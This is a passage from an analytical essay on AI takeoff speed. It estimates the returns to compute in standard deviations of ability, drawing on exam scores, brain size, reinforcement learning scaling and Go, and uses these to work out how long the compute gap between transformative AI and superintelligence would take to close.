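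Time horizons also have problems as a scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with different statistical models and examines when the measure is useful. Another problem for studying takeoff is that human working time is a poor measure for tasks that no human could finish.

### Greenblatt's standard deviations

In work published by Redwood Research in June 2025, Greenblatt tried to measure AI progress against the spread of ability among human professionals. He asked how much each further tenfold increase in effective compute would improve AI systems once they match the top humans, and called his answer more speculative and confusing than his usual work. He guessed that a laboratory could use each tenfold increase to run three times as many copies of the AI, make each copy 1.25 times as fast and make it more skilled.

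He offered two models of the gain in skill. In the *rank-order* model, an AI improves its rank within a profession 20-fold, for example from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th. In the *standard-deviation* model, ability within a profession follows a normal distribution and the AI moves up by about 1.2 standard deviations. He stressed that 1.2 sounds more precise than it is, and that he meant a bit above 1 with huge error bars.

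The two models give different results at different levels. The table shows both for a profession with 2 million members. Levels beyond the best human represent the best person from several copies of the whole profession, as if on several Earths.

| Starting point | After one order of magnitude, standard-deviation model | After one order of magnitude, rank-order model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above the median, rank 45,000 | Rank 1,400 | Rank 2,300 |
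| 3 above, rank 2,700 | Rank 27 | Rank 135 |
| 4 above, rank 63 | Best of 5 Earths | Rank 3 |
| 5 above, best of about 2 Earths | Best of 1,800 Earths | Best of 35 Earths |

The standard-deviation model predicts much faster progress near the top of the human range than the rank-order model does, because each extra standard deviation in a normal distribution leaves far fewer people above it than the last. Greenblatt prefers the standard-deviation model overall, but he expects slower progress than it predicts around the level of the best humans, because AI systems have historically taken a while to cross the human range. He thinks the rank-order model is better around that level but predicts progress that is too slow above it.

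His main evidence is the percentiles that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored on the same exams. He converted each percentile into standard deviations and took the difference. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE (an entrance exam for graduate school), 1.2 on the law school admission test, 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE and 1.9 on AP calculus (a course American pupils take before university). The average lead is 1.2. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more, so each tenfold increase added about 1 standard deviation.

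Greenblatt found a similar figure for OpenAI's early reasoning models. On both Codeforces, a programming contest site, and AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, o1 was about 1 standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 was about 1 standard deviation better than o1. Training o3 took ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thought a similar increase from o1-preview to o1 was plausible. He believed the extra compute went into the later, trial-and-error stage of training rather than pretraining, so the result might understate what a balanced increase across both stages would achieve.

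Exam results are an imperfect guide to performance in professions. School pupils take the SAT, and their standard deviation differs from that of working scientists. Exams also suit language models unusually well because the questions are short and resemble the training text. Greenblatt acknowledged the mismatch between populations but thought other errors mattered more.

So the data from language models suggest about 1. Greenblatt's 1.2 is higher partly because game-playing AI and brain size suggest larger numbers, and partly because he was estimating returns *after* AI systems can fully automate AI research. He reasoned that returns are more likely to be high if AI systems have got that far. He said his estimate for the current level of capability would probably be substantially lower.

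He also clarified that he meant a tenfold gain from better algorithms, not ten times as many chips. Some algorithmic advances make a model cheaper or faster without making it smarter, so in his picture a laboratory gives up little skill to get the extra copies and speed. If it put everything into skill, he thought the gain might only rise to 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations. By contrast, a laboratory that uses more physical compute to train a larger model gets one that costs more to run. Greenblatt assumes that running costs roughly triple when training compute rises tenfold.

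His figure therefore doesn't directly apply to a takeoff by scaling alone. For physical compute at today's level of capability, his evidence seems to better support a gain of 1 standard deviation or somewhat less per tenfold increase. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, the 3.3-fold increase in his own example would raise capability by about 0.6 standard deviations.

### Brain size and IQ

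The highest estimate comes from human brains. People whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests, and one standard deviation of volume is about 12%. To get from a normal brain to one ten times as large takes about 20 steps of 12%, so

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.12}\times 0.3 \approx 20\times 0.3 = 6.$$

If training compute is proportional to brain size, ten times the compute buys 6 standard deviations.

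Davidson made the same argument two years earlier with slightly different numbers. He assumed that a 10% larger brain adds 5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is 24 successive 10% increases, which gives 120 points, or 8 standard deviations. He described this as "extrapolating heroically".

Both also considered ways to translate brain size into training compute that give lower returns. A brain ten times as large does ten times as much computation over a lifetime of learning, which gives the figures of 6 and 8. But if it corresponds to a model ten times as large, that model also needs about ten times the data, so training takes 100 times the compute. That halves the return to 3 or 4 standard deviations. Greenblatt added that connections between neurons may increase faster than brain volume. If they grow with the square of volume, the return is again 3. If their growth is halfway between linear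 and quadratic, the return is about 4, although he gives 5 in his note.

A bigger problem is that the correlation between brain size and IQ may not be entirely causal. Ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers IQ in other ways. Harmful mutations could do the same, so some people with large brains may score well because they have fewer mutations, rather than because of the extra volume. If half of the correlation is causal, all the figures above halve. The figures could also be too low, because people with larger brains don't get more experience to learn from, whereas developers can increase a model's data along with its size.

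The argument also extrapolates far beyond the data. Nearly all adults have a brain within about 25% of the average volume, and the argument extends the slope in that narrow band to a brain 20 standard deviations from the average. IQ has the same problem because an IQ score indicates rank within a population. Fewer than one person in a hundred trillion would be 8 standard deviations above average, so no existing population is large enough to measure such a score. Greenblatt guesses that human variation ends somewhere between 7 and 9 standard deviations above average.

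Brains and language models also have different architectures. Evolution had a very long time to adjust the human brain to its size, and human brains vary within a single design. The slope within that design may differ from the slope for a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Greenblatt puts more weight on the record of machine learning than on brains because he imagines that automated AI research would roughly continue the existing trend, at least at first. He expects AI to move closer to the brain's curve once it is well beyond human level.

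### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

A tenfold increase in compute can go into *reinforcement learning* instead of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led it to correct answers. OpenAI used this method to teach o1 to write out long chains of reasoning. Since the first such models came out in September 2024, the frontier of the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as *A Rosetta Stone*, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. These rates measure progress over time, not the return on compute, but the difference between them shows how much reinforcement learning contributed.

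Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that these gains took little compute only because they started from almost nothing. He compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots accuracy on AIME against the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against inference compute, the amount of thinking per problem. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but both axes are logarithmic and cover about two orders of magnitude, so Ord could compare the slopes. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%.

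Accuracy rises half as steeply with reinforcement learning compute as with inference compute, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. Matching a 100-fold increase in inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, and matching a threefold increase takes ten times as much. Ord checked this against a later chart for o3, where accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning. He also found that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same scores, which is consistent with o3 having had ten times as much reinforcement learning.

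Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step between successive GPT generations up to GPT-4, improves capability as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. By his ratio, matching that improvement would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

Laboratories could afford the first few tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute because they started from so little. In Ord's illustration, the step from o1 to o3 raises total training compute by 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used in pretraining. Greenblatt's 1 standard deviation for that step would then work out at 27 standard deviations per tenfold increase in *total* compute, a rate nobody believes will last. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold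 increase in it multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached parity between the two.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the framing useful but replies that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. The first objection seems right, since the slopes come mostly from one company's charts and one mathematics competition. Ord's comparison also treats reinforcement learning and inference as competing uses of compute, when they partly depend on each other. A model can make good use of 30 times as many tokens only because reinforcement learning taught it how, so some of the gain attributed to inference comes from training.

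Later work suggests that no single ratio could hold anyway. *Scaling* in this stage follows an S-curve, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). When the researchers fitted a power law to a run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours of chip time, it predicted that performance would eventually reach 100%, but the actual curve flattened out near 65%. If $R_0$ is performance at the start and $A$ is the ceiling, their curve is

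$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

and its slope with respect to the logarithm of compute is

$$\frac{dR}{d\ln C} = \frac{B\,(R-R_0)(A-R)}{A-R_0}.$$

The curve is steepest halfway up and nearly flat at both ends, so a tenfold increase in compute can add a lot of capability in the middle but almost none near either end.

Ord's 20% and 80% fall on the steep middle part of the S-curve, so they don't show what happens near the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that most training runs never reach the plateau, and that a straight line on a logarithmic axis fits them as well as the S-curve does. Both fits explain more than 99% of the variation on average. But in mathematics their predictions are highly reliable only up to about twice the compute, far short of a tenfold increase, and they are less reliable for coding and planning.

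The ceiling is specific to a particular model and method. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint law in which the return on reinforcement learning depends on the pretrained model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. A laboratory with ten times the compute would presumably scale up both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but none of these studies measures the effect of doing so on frontier models.

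### Above the human range

Most of takeoff happens above the level of top professionals, where there is no distribution of human exam scores to compare AI with. Games are the best-studied case of AI going well past that level. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Players of such games have *Elo* ratings, and a player with a 400-point lead is favored by about 10 to 1.

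Greenblatt estimated the program's progress from a published training curve. Between hours 15 and 40 of training, its rating rose from about 2,400 Elo, roughly the level of the 1,000th best human, to 4,000, somewhat better than the best human. He estimated that this was a gain of 1.9 standard deviations from a bit less than three times the compute, or around 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute.

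Greenblatt trusted a range of 2 to 4 more than the single estimate of 4. Progress within one training run can look misleadingly fast, because the program learns in smaller steps towards the end and the best model size changes with the amount of compute. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. The program also searches through possible moves while it plays, and he thought the return might be closer to 1 without that search.

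The example also shows that the practical effect of a standard deviation varies widely between tasks. A lead of 1,600 Elo means 10,000 to 1 odds of winning, so in Go fewer than 2 standard deviations separate a strong professional from a player who would practically never lose to them. On a law school exam, the same difference means a much better score.

Go programs kept improving after they passed the best human. Greenblatt guesses that the best Go program $10^{25}$ FLOP could produce today would be 3 to 8 orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond that point. He thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. His rank-order model allows only a factor of 20 in rank for each order of magnitude, so he thinks it understates improvement this far above the best human.

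Whether returns to compute look steady can depend on how ability is measured. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the average reward of its agents doesn't rise smoothly with training compute, but that an Elo-type rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and can be extrapolated over two orders of magnitude. The paper also describes an older measure, *intrinsic performance*, which rates an agent by the least compute needed to match it. Returns can't steepen or flatten on this measure, because it defines ability as an amount of compute.

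Go is also an unusually favourable case for scaling. The rules are exact, every game ends with a clear result, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Language models learn largely from what people have written, so Ord expects their progress to slow at least somewhat near the top of the human range, where they can no longer copy better techniques from anyone. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes their training more like Go, but many kinds of professional work cannot be checked quickly and reliably.

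Even if skill keeps rising, further gains may stop being worth much. To test this, Greenblatt suggests comparing good humans with the best ones. In AI research, the best scientists at a company get far more out of the same chips than the median scientist does, so returns show no sign of diminishing at the top of the human range. But 6 standard deviations beyond the best human is further than the distance from the median to the best, and he thinks returns could fall steeply just beyond the human range.

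Greenblatt also proposed measuring how quickly AI systems move through the range of human ability at an AI company, without relying on exams or brains. If they took two years to go from the level of the median employee to that of the best few researchers, perhaps 3 standard deviations higher, and effective compute grew 15-fold a year, they would gain about 1.3 standard deviations per order of magnitude of effective compute. This rate would be measured on the relevant work, just below the level where the extrapolation begins. He thinks this might prove the best method, but nobody can use it until AI systems have nearly crossed that range.

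## How far the first transformative system stands from superintelligence

Given an estimate of how much ability a tenfold increase in compute buys, you can calculate the compute gap instead of assuming it. Suppose superintelligence is $D$ standard deviations more able than the first transformative system, and each order of magnitude of compute adds $r$ standard deviations. The gap is then $D/r$ orders of magnitude, and a takeoff by scaling alone lasts

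$$t = \frac{D}{r\,\log_{10} g}$$

years, where $g$ is the yearly growth factor of the largest training run.

Greenblatt's note for Redwood Research describes a system that could serve as the threshold for superintelligence, one about 6 standard deviations better than the best human. In a profession of 2 million people, the best member is about 5 standard deviations above the median, so the system is further ahead of the best human than the best human is ahead of the median one. Greenblatt imagines 20 million copies of it, each thinking 200 times as fast as a person, and expects them to outcompete humanity wherever progress depends mainly on thinking.

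If the first transformative system is about as good as the best human, $D$ is 6. At Greenblatt's central guess of 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude of compute, the gap is 5 orders of magnitude, which would take about 7 years to close if compute grows fivefold a year. At 6 standard deviations per order of magnitude, his highest figure from brain size, the gap is one order of magnitude and would take 1.4 years to close. Even at 8, Davidson's figure from his version of the brain-size argument, closing the gap would take 13 months.

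A weaker first transformative system is further from superintelligence. In the table, the starting level and the return on compute vary, while the threshold for superintelligence and the fivefold growth stay the same.

| The first transformative system matches | 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude | 3 per order of magnitude | 6 per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median professional | 9.2 orders of magnitude, 13 years | 3.7 orders, 5.2 years | 1.8 orders, 2.6 years |
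| A professional 2 standard deviations above the median | 7.5 orders, 11 years | 3 orders, 4.3 years | 1.5 orders, 2.1 years |
| The best human | 5 orders, 7.2 years | 2 orders, 2.9 years | 1 order, 1.4 years |

These figures assume that the return stays the same over a range where nobody has measured it, so they aren't forecasts. They also depend on how superintelligence is defined. If it only has to be 3 standard deviations better than the best human, the bottom-left cell falls from 7.2 years to 3.6. If its lead over the best human has to be twice the best human's lead over the median professional, as in the AI Futures Project's definition, the cell rises to about 12 years.

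Forecasters also measure takeoff from different starting points, often without saying so. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately have a milder version of it in mind. As a result, they seem to expect a longer takeoff than they would under a stricter definition.

### What a 3.3-fold gap would require

At 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude, the 3.3-fold gap in Greenblatt's one-year example amounts to only about 0.6 standard deviations. That would move the 63rd best member of a profession of 2 million up to about fourth. A system that started level with the best human, or slightly ahead, would come to match the best person among the populations of about 50 Earths. This is a real improvement, but it covers only a tenth of the distance to superintelligence.

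For 3.3 times the compute to cover all 6 standard deviations, each order of magnitude of compute would have to add 11.5 standard deviations. That is nearly twice Greenblatt's highest figure from brain size and almost three times his figure for Go. If each order of magnitude adds only 1.2, the first transformative system would have to be about 5.4 standard deviations better than the best human, and it would be very strange if no earlier system had been transformatively useful.

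A milder combination of assumptions also works, but only barely. Discussing Go in 2025, Greenblatt described a player 3 standard deviations above the best human as strongly superhuman. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 6 standard deviations, 3.3 times the compute adds 3.1. So the example holds if transformative AI matches the best human, superintelligence is 3 standard deviations better, and returns to compute are as steep as the most generous reading of the brain data allows.

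In the same discussion, Greenblatt expected takeoff to last from six months to a few years, depending on what one counts as takeoff, with some chance that it would last about a decade. He didn't limit this estimate to scaling alone.

### Davidson's evidence for a wider gap

Standard deviations are an awkward unit for a system that writes better than most people but fails at simple errands. Davidson instead used the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. He illustrated the gap between 20% and 100% with a drawing by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising flood. Arithmetic and chess are already under water, while science and art are still on the peaks. The gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering a fifth of the land, weighted by economic value, to covering all of it.

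Apart from brain size, he used these pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the AI of 2023 | AGI needs about $10^{36}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and a 300-fold scale-up of the best AI of 2023, to about $10^{27}$, probably wouldn't manage 20% of tasks | Less than about 9 |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large, and two more improvements of that size might cross the gap | About 5 |
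| Language benchmarks | Extrapolated trends solve some tests about 4 orders of magnitude before others, and economic tasks vary more than tests do | More than 4 |
| Length of tasks | Training on tasks that take seconds might be enough for 20% of the economy, while the rest might need training on tasks that take months | More than 5 |
| Partial automation | If it is hard to automate part of a job, AI that can do so easily may be nearly good enough to do the whole job | Smaller |

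Based on these, his best guess was 4. He thought a gap much below 2 didn't fit how AI abilities had grown with compute, and it would also leave little room for AI to be much better at some tasks than at others.

None of this is strong evidence. The row on GPT-2 and GPT-3 rests on Davidson's impression of how the two models compare. Astral Codex Ten similarly judges that GPT-4, with about 2 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, probably improved on it by less than the difference between AI that does 20% of human jobs and AI that does them all. The row on task length depends on the assumption that the compute needed per training example rises in proportion to task length across about 5 orders of magnitude, from ten seconds to a month. The upper limit of 9 orders of magnitude assumes that AGI needs $10^{36}$ FLOP. If it needs $10^{31}$, as in Davidson's alternative run, the same reasoning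 gives a limit of 4.

His gap also ends at AGI, so it doesn't include the distance from AGI to superintelligence. Even his lower bound of one order of magnitude is about three times the compute gap in Greenblatt's example.

### Why AI might become transformative late

A small gap is more plausible if AI becomes transformatively useful only once it is very good. One reason to expect this is that half-automated work still waits for people. Davidson's model puts numbers on the delay. Suppose AI takes over a fraction $x$ of the tasks in some line of work. People then concentrate on what is left, so each remaining task gets $1/(1-x)$ times as much human labour, and AI at least keeps pace on its own tasks. Extra AI labour raises output further, but the tasks that only humans can do hold it back. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of that bottleneck, total output rises by a factor between

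$$\frac{1}{1-x}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{(1-x)^3}.$$

Automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. He reaches the upper figure in each range by assuming an unlimited supply of AI labour.

The same formulas apply to research. At one of Greenblatt's intermediate milestones, AI effectively triples the labour going into research and development. To triple output, AI must automate at least 31% of tasks under the upper formula and 67% under the lower one. If the remaining tasks were spread evenly over Davidson's 4 orders of magnitude, AGI would be 3.5 orders away at 31% automation and 1.7 at 67%. At fivefold annual growth, those gaps would take 5 years and 2.4 years to close.

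The early gains may be smaller than the formula implies, because companies have to reorganise work to get them. Davidson cites a 2018 study by Brynjolfsson which found that most occupations contain some tasks suited to machine learning, but that AI could fully automate few occupations. Employers usually had to redesign the job to benefit.

Reliability has a similar effect. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, checking an AI's attempt takes three, and the person has to start again if the attempt is wrong. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the person spends eight hours on average, a saving of a fifth. At 90% the average falls to four hours, and at 99% to about three. The largest proportional saving comes when the AI is reliable enough to go unchecked, which brings the person's time close to zero. Reliability matters most in work where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. A programmer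 with good automated tests can use a much less reliable system, so coding is a likely place for AI to become useful early.

Slow adoption is a weaker argument for a small compute gap, although it could delay AI's effects on the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that takeoff will be abrupt, has seriously suggested that self-driving cars may still not be on general sale when AI ends the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that he expects regulators to hold up the cars, while a dangerous AI wouldn't need their approval. For similar reasons, Davidson thought AI might well become able to kill everyone before it actually added $10 trillion a year to world output. But Greenblatt starts his interval when AI is *capable* of being transformatively useful. If companies take two years to adopt such a system, that interval doesn't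 get shorter, though people outside the AI companies see less of it.

### Why AI might become transformative early

AI improves unevenly, which widens the gap between transformative AI and superintelligence. A system can be transformative because of what it does best, but it isn't superintelligent until it is far better than humans at practically everything, including what it does worst. Suppose a system becomes transformative when it matches the best humans in a few valuable fields, while its weakest important skills lag by 3 standard deviations. Those skills then have to gain 9 standard deviations instead of 6. At 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude, the lag adds 2.5 orders of magnitude to the gap, or about three and a half years at fivefold annual growth.

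In his note, Greenblatt expects AI to be radically superhuman at some subtasks by the time it competes with top experts in a whole profession. He pictures the AI that first automates AI research as half a standard deviation below the best humans in that field and a full standard deviation below the best humans in other fields, which is a small spread. Davidson gave only limited weight to the brain-size argument for a small gap because he thought AI's comparative advantages could be large enough for quite limited systems to automate many tasks.

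Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that transforms the world almost as much. Astral Codex Ten applies the same reasoning to inventions in general. If you can build something impressive this year, you could probably have built a slightly less impressive version last year, and people would have wanted that too. Companies competing to make AI useful have a strong incentive to sell the weaker version.

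If Christiano's argument is right, many weaker systems will precede transformative AI, and the first transformative system will be only slightly better than the one before it. That system could still be close to superintelligence if usefulness rises very steeply with compute. To conclude that the gap is wide, one must also assume that systems well short of superintelligence could do plenty of valuable work.

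### Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's replies

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will exist first but denies that it must have nearly the same effect. An AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights needn't have 95% of the later system's ability. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, its pile of uranium and graphite was almost critical but produced no useful power. DeepMind's first AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to begin replacing other methods. Yudkowsky also suggests that there was no company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

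The gap could be small even if ability rises smoothly with compute. An Astral Codex Ten post describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The AI improves at a steady rate, but nearly all of the effect comes in one year because it has to reach a certain level of ability before it is useful. Of the arguments for a small gap, this one best fits Greenblatt's smooth and short takeoff.

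Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is the jump from chimpanzees to humans. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase changed the world much, leading to agriculture and nuclear weapons. A fourfold increase is 0.6 orders of magnitude, close to the gap in Greenblatt's example. If a network four times as large also needs four times the data, training takes 16 times the compute, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. If compute grows fivefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about ten months and a 16-fold increase about 21 months.

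Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes could make them much better at both, whereas AI companies look for such changes all the time. Yudkowsky answers that humans weren't selected for building reactors either, and that their sudden generality shows that small changes in design can open up many fields at once. Christiano's argument is stronger for language models, because companies optimised them for usefulness and sold them long before they could replace a professional. The chimpanzee comparison is also weaker evidence about the compute gap than it appears from the numbers, because a chimpanzee-level AI wouldn't be transformative and the comparison therefore mostly concerns progress before takeoff starts.

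Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, also argues that the gap is small, but for a different reason. He doesn't think language models will ever scale to superintelligence, and expects it to come from a new kind of AI that learns more like the brain. Once that AI does anything impressive that language models can't, he thinks superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. Language models became useful by imitating human text, but Byrnes's AI would have to work out almost everything for itself, so nearly all the research would come before it was useful. He compares it with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game system, which needed a lot of development to reach the level of a skilled human but very little more to go far beyond it.

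Greenblatt disputes the comparison. By his estimates for Go, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times the compute, or two to three and a half years if compute grows fivefold a year. He also expects researchers to start with a weaker version of any new method, probably running in a huge data centre, and to combine it with language models or train it on human data. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help such a system, since people don't learn by automatically repeating whatever they hear.

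If Byrnes is right, takeoff could be short, but that wouldn't support Greenblatt's claim about scaling alone. In Byrnes's account, little research separates the first transformative system from superintelligence, and most of the progress comes from an insight. If language models become transformative first, however, takeoff begins with them, and its length depends on how long researchers take to find the new method.

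### Has AI already crossed the start line?

Some people think takeoff has already begun. In one online discussion, a participant argued that current systems fall short of AGI but are better than most people in some areas and already make programmers and mathematicians more productive. Another replied that the world has clearly not yet been transformed in the way Christiano had in mind.

Revenue is a rough test of takeoff speed, and a proponent of slow takeoff used it in a 2023 argument with Byrnes. The proponent assumed that, for believers in fast takeoff, the highest yearly AI revenue before explosive growth is equally likely to fall in any tenfold step between $10 million and $10 trillion. He or she put that year's revenue from large general-purpose models at about $1 billion, which is two of the six steps. That ruled out a third of the probability, which should raise the odds in favour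 of slow takeoff by half. At $100 billion, two thirds would be ruled out and the odds would be triple their starting value. Byrnes replied that he had made no such prediction. He doesn't consider language models early AGI, so he said his belief in fast takeoff implies nothing about their sales, much as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. That is a fair defence unless language models transform the economy, because takeoff would then have started without the new method he expects.

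Davidson sets a demanding starting point of AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. He estimated that automating even 1% would add about $500 billion a year to world output. In 2023, estimates of the AI market's size ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

Another participant in these debates expects that AI won't be particularly transformative until it is extremely powerful, because companies are scaling it up much faster than it produces economic value. If so, transformative AI has not arrived yet, and the gap between it and superintelligence is smaller than the one Davidson describes.

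Revenue measures how much AI is used, but Davidson and Greenblatt both define the start by what AI *could* do. Whether AI has reached the start by that definition depends heavily on how much compute AGI needs. If effective compute has grown 15-fold a year since Davidson's report, as Greenblatt's estimate implies, the best systems are now at very roughly $2\times10^{28}$ FLOP. Davidson's best guess for the 20% level was $10^{32}$, nearly four orders of magnitude higher. But if AGI needs only $10^{31}$ and the 20% level is three orders of magnitude below that, at $10^{28}$, AI has already passed it.

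Software development inside the AI companies is the best candidate for an early start. Suppose writing code had taken up a third of the engineers' time at one of these companies, and AI now wrote all of it. By Davidson's formulas, automating that third of their work would multiply output by between 1.5 and 3.4. Only the upper end of that range would reach Greenblatt's milestone of tripled research labour.

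The length of takeoff depends heavily on which system counts as the start. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2028, the latest date that fits what Greenblatt thought pretty likely in 2024. If takeoff starts with the coding systems of mid-2026, it lasts two and a half years, and the compute gap is about 56-fold if compute grows fivefold a year. If it starts at the beginning of 2028, with a system that can readily do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, it lasts one year and the gap is fivefold. With a mid-2026 start, takeoff is short only if superintelligence arrives by about mid-2027.

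## How fast and at what cost compute can be scaled at that point

Takeoff can be short even with a wide gap if compute is growing fast enough when the first transformative system arrives. Greenblatt thought this was possible if training runs were still fairly cheap at that point, perhaps under $100 billion. A company that spent $1 billion on its last model can probably find $10 billion for the next. If the last model cost 3% of the world's annual output, almost nobody could pay for one ten times as large.

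### What makes training runs grow

Without better algorithms, three factors in Davidson's breakdown remain: global spending on AI chips, the share of those chips used for the largest training run, and the number of operations per dollar. Multiplying the first two gives the cost of the run.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year. Together, these imply compute growth of about 5.2-fold a year, enough to explain the whole trend. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

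Greenblatt expects growth to slow to 3.5-fold a year. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), he gets this figure by multiplying 2.6-fold growth in spending by 1.35-fold growth in FLOP per dollar. Much of the difference from the past fivefold trend comes from the length of training runs. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and without that the trend would be about 3.6-fold. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a laboratory that is still training last year's design misses out on this year's better algorithms. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027.

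That limit matters for small gaps. If a laboratory's training runs already last nine months when transformative AI arrives, the laboratory can no longer cross a 3.3-fold gap just by running them longer.

### Growth with and without headroom

*Headroom* is how much further compute can rise by spending more or redirecting existing chips, before the world needs new factories and power plants. While there is headroom, the largest training run can grow much faster than the world's supply of chips. Once that run uses the largest share of the supply it can get, it can grow only as fast as the supply does, which depends on chip factories, electricity and how much the economy can spare. If spending also stops rising, compute can grow only as chips improve.

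The table shows how much this matters. The rate of 2.5 is how fast the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The rate of 1.4 is a round figure for growth from better chips alone.

| Source of growth | Yearly growth | 3.3-fold gap | 10-fold gap | 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full trend since 2020, including longer runs | 5-fold | 9 months | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
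| More spending and better chips, with constant run length | 3.5-fold | 1 year | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| Share of chips at its ceiling, chip production still growing | 2.5-fold | 1.3 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| Spending flat, better chips only | 1.4-fold | 3.6 years | 6.8 years | 14 years |

Even a small gap can take years to close if compute growth has slowed. In the bottom row, Greenblatt's 3.3-fold gap takes more than three and a half years.

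Chips also improve unevenly. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A takeoff that depended on better chips alone could speed up or stall depending on Nvidia's release schedule.

### How much headroom is left

In 2023, Davidson estimated that the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run could still rise by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, but that by 2030 it could rise by only 1 or 2. He expected the share to grow about threefold a year after a "wake-up", when companies and governments grasp what advanced AI is worth, until it hit a ceiling. The threefold figure looks too high for his own model, though. His growth rate of 72%, compounded continuously, only doubles the share each year. Doubling also matches the fall in his overall growth rate, from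 0.7 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, when the share stops rising. If the share doubled each year, it would take about three to seven years to rise by 1 to 2 orders of magnitude.

Comparing the largest recorded training run with the AI chips already in operation gives a rough idea of how much room remains. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run in its records at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, took 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 16 million H100s. Running all of them for three months would give 35 billion H100-hours, about 140 times what Grok 4 used. That increase of 2.1 orders of magnitude is already close to the top of Davidson's range for 2030.

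This ceiling is generous, since no company could get every chip in the world. The true headroom may also be smaller because some laboratories, which now disclose little about their training runs, have probably trained models with more compute than Grok 4. But a nine-month run would add another half an order of magnitude.

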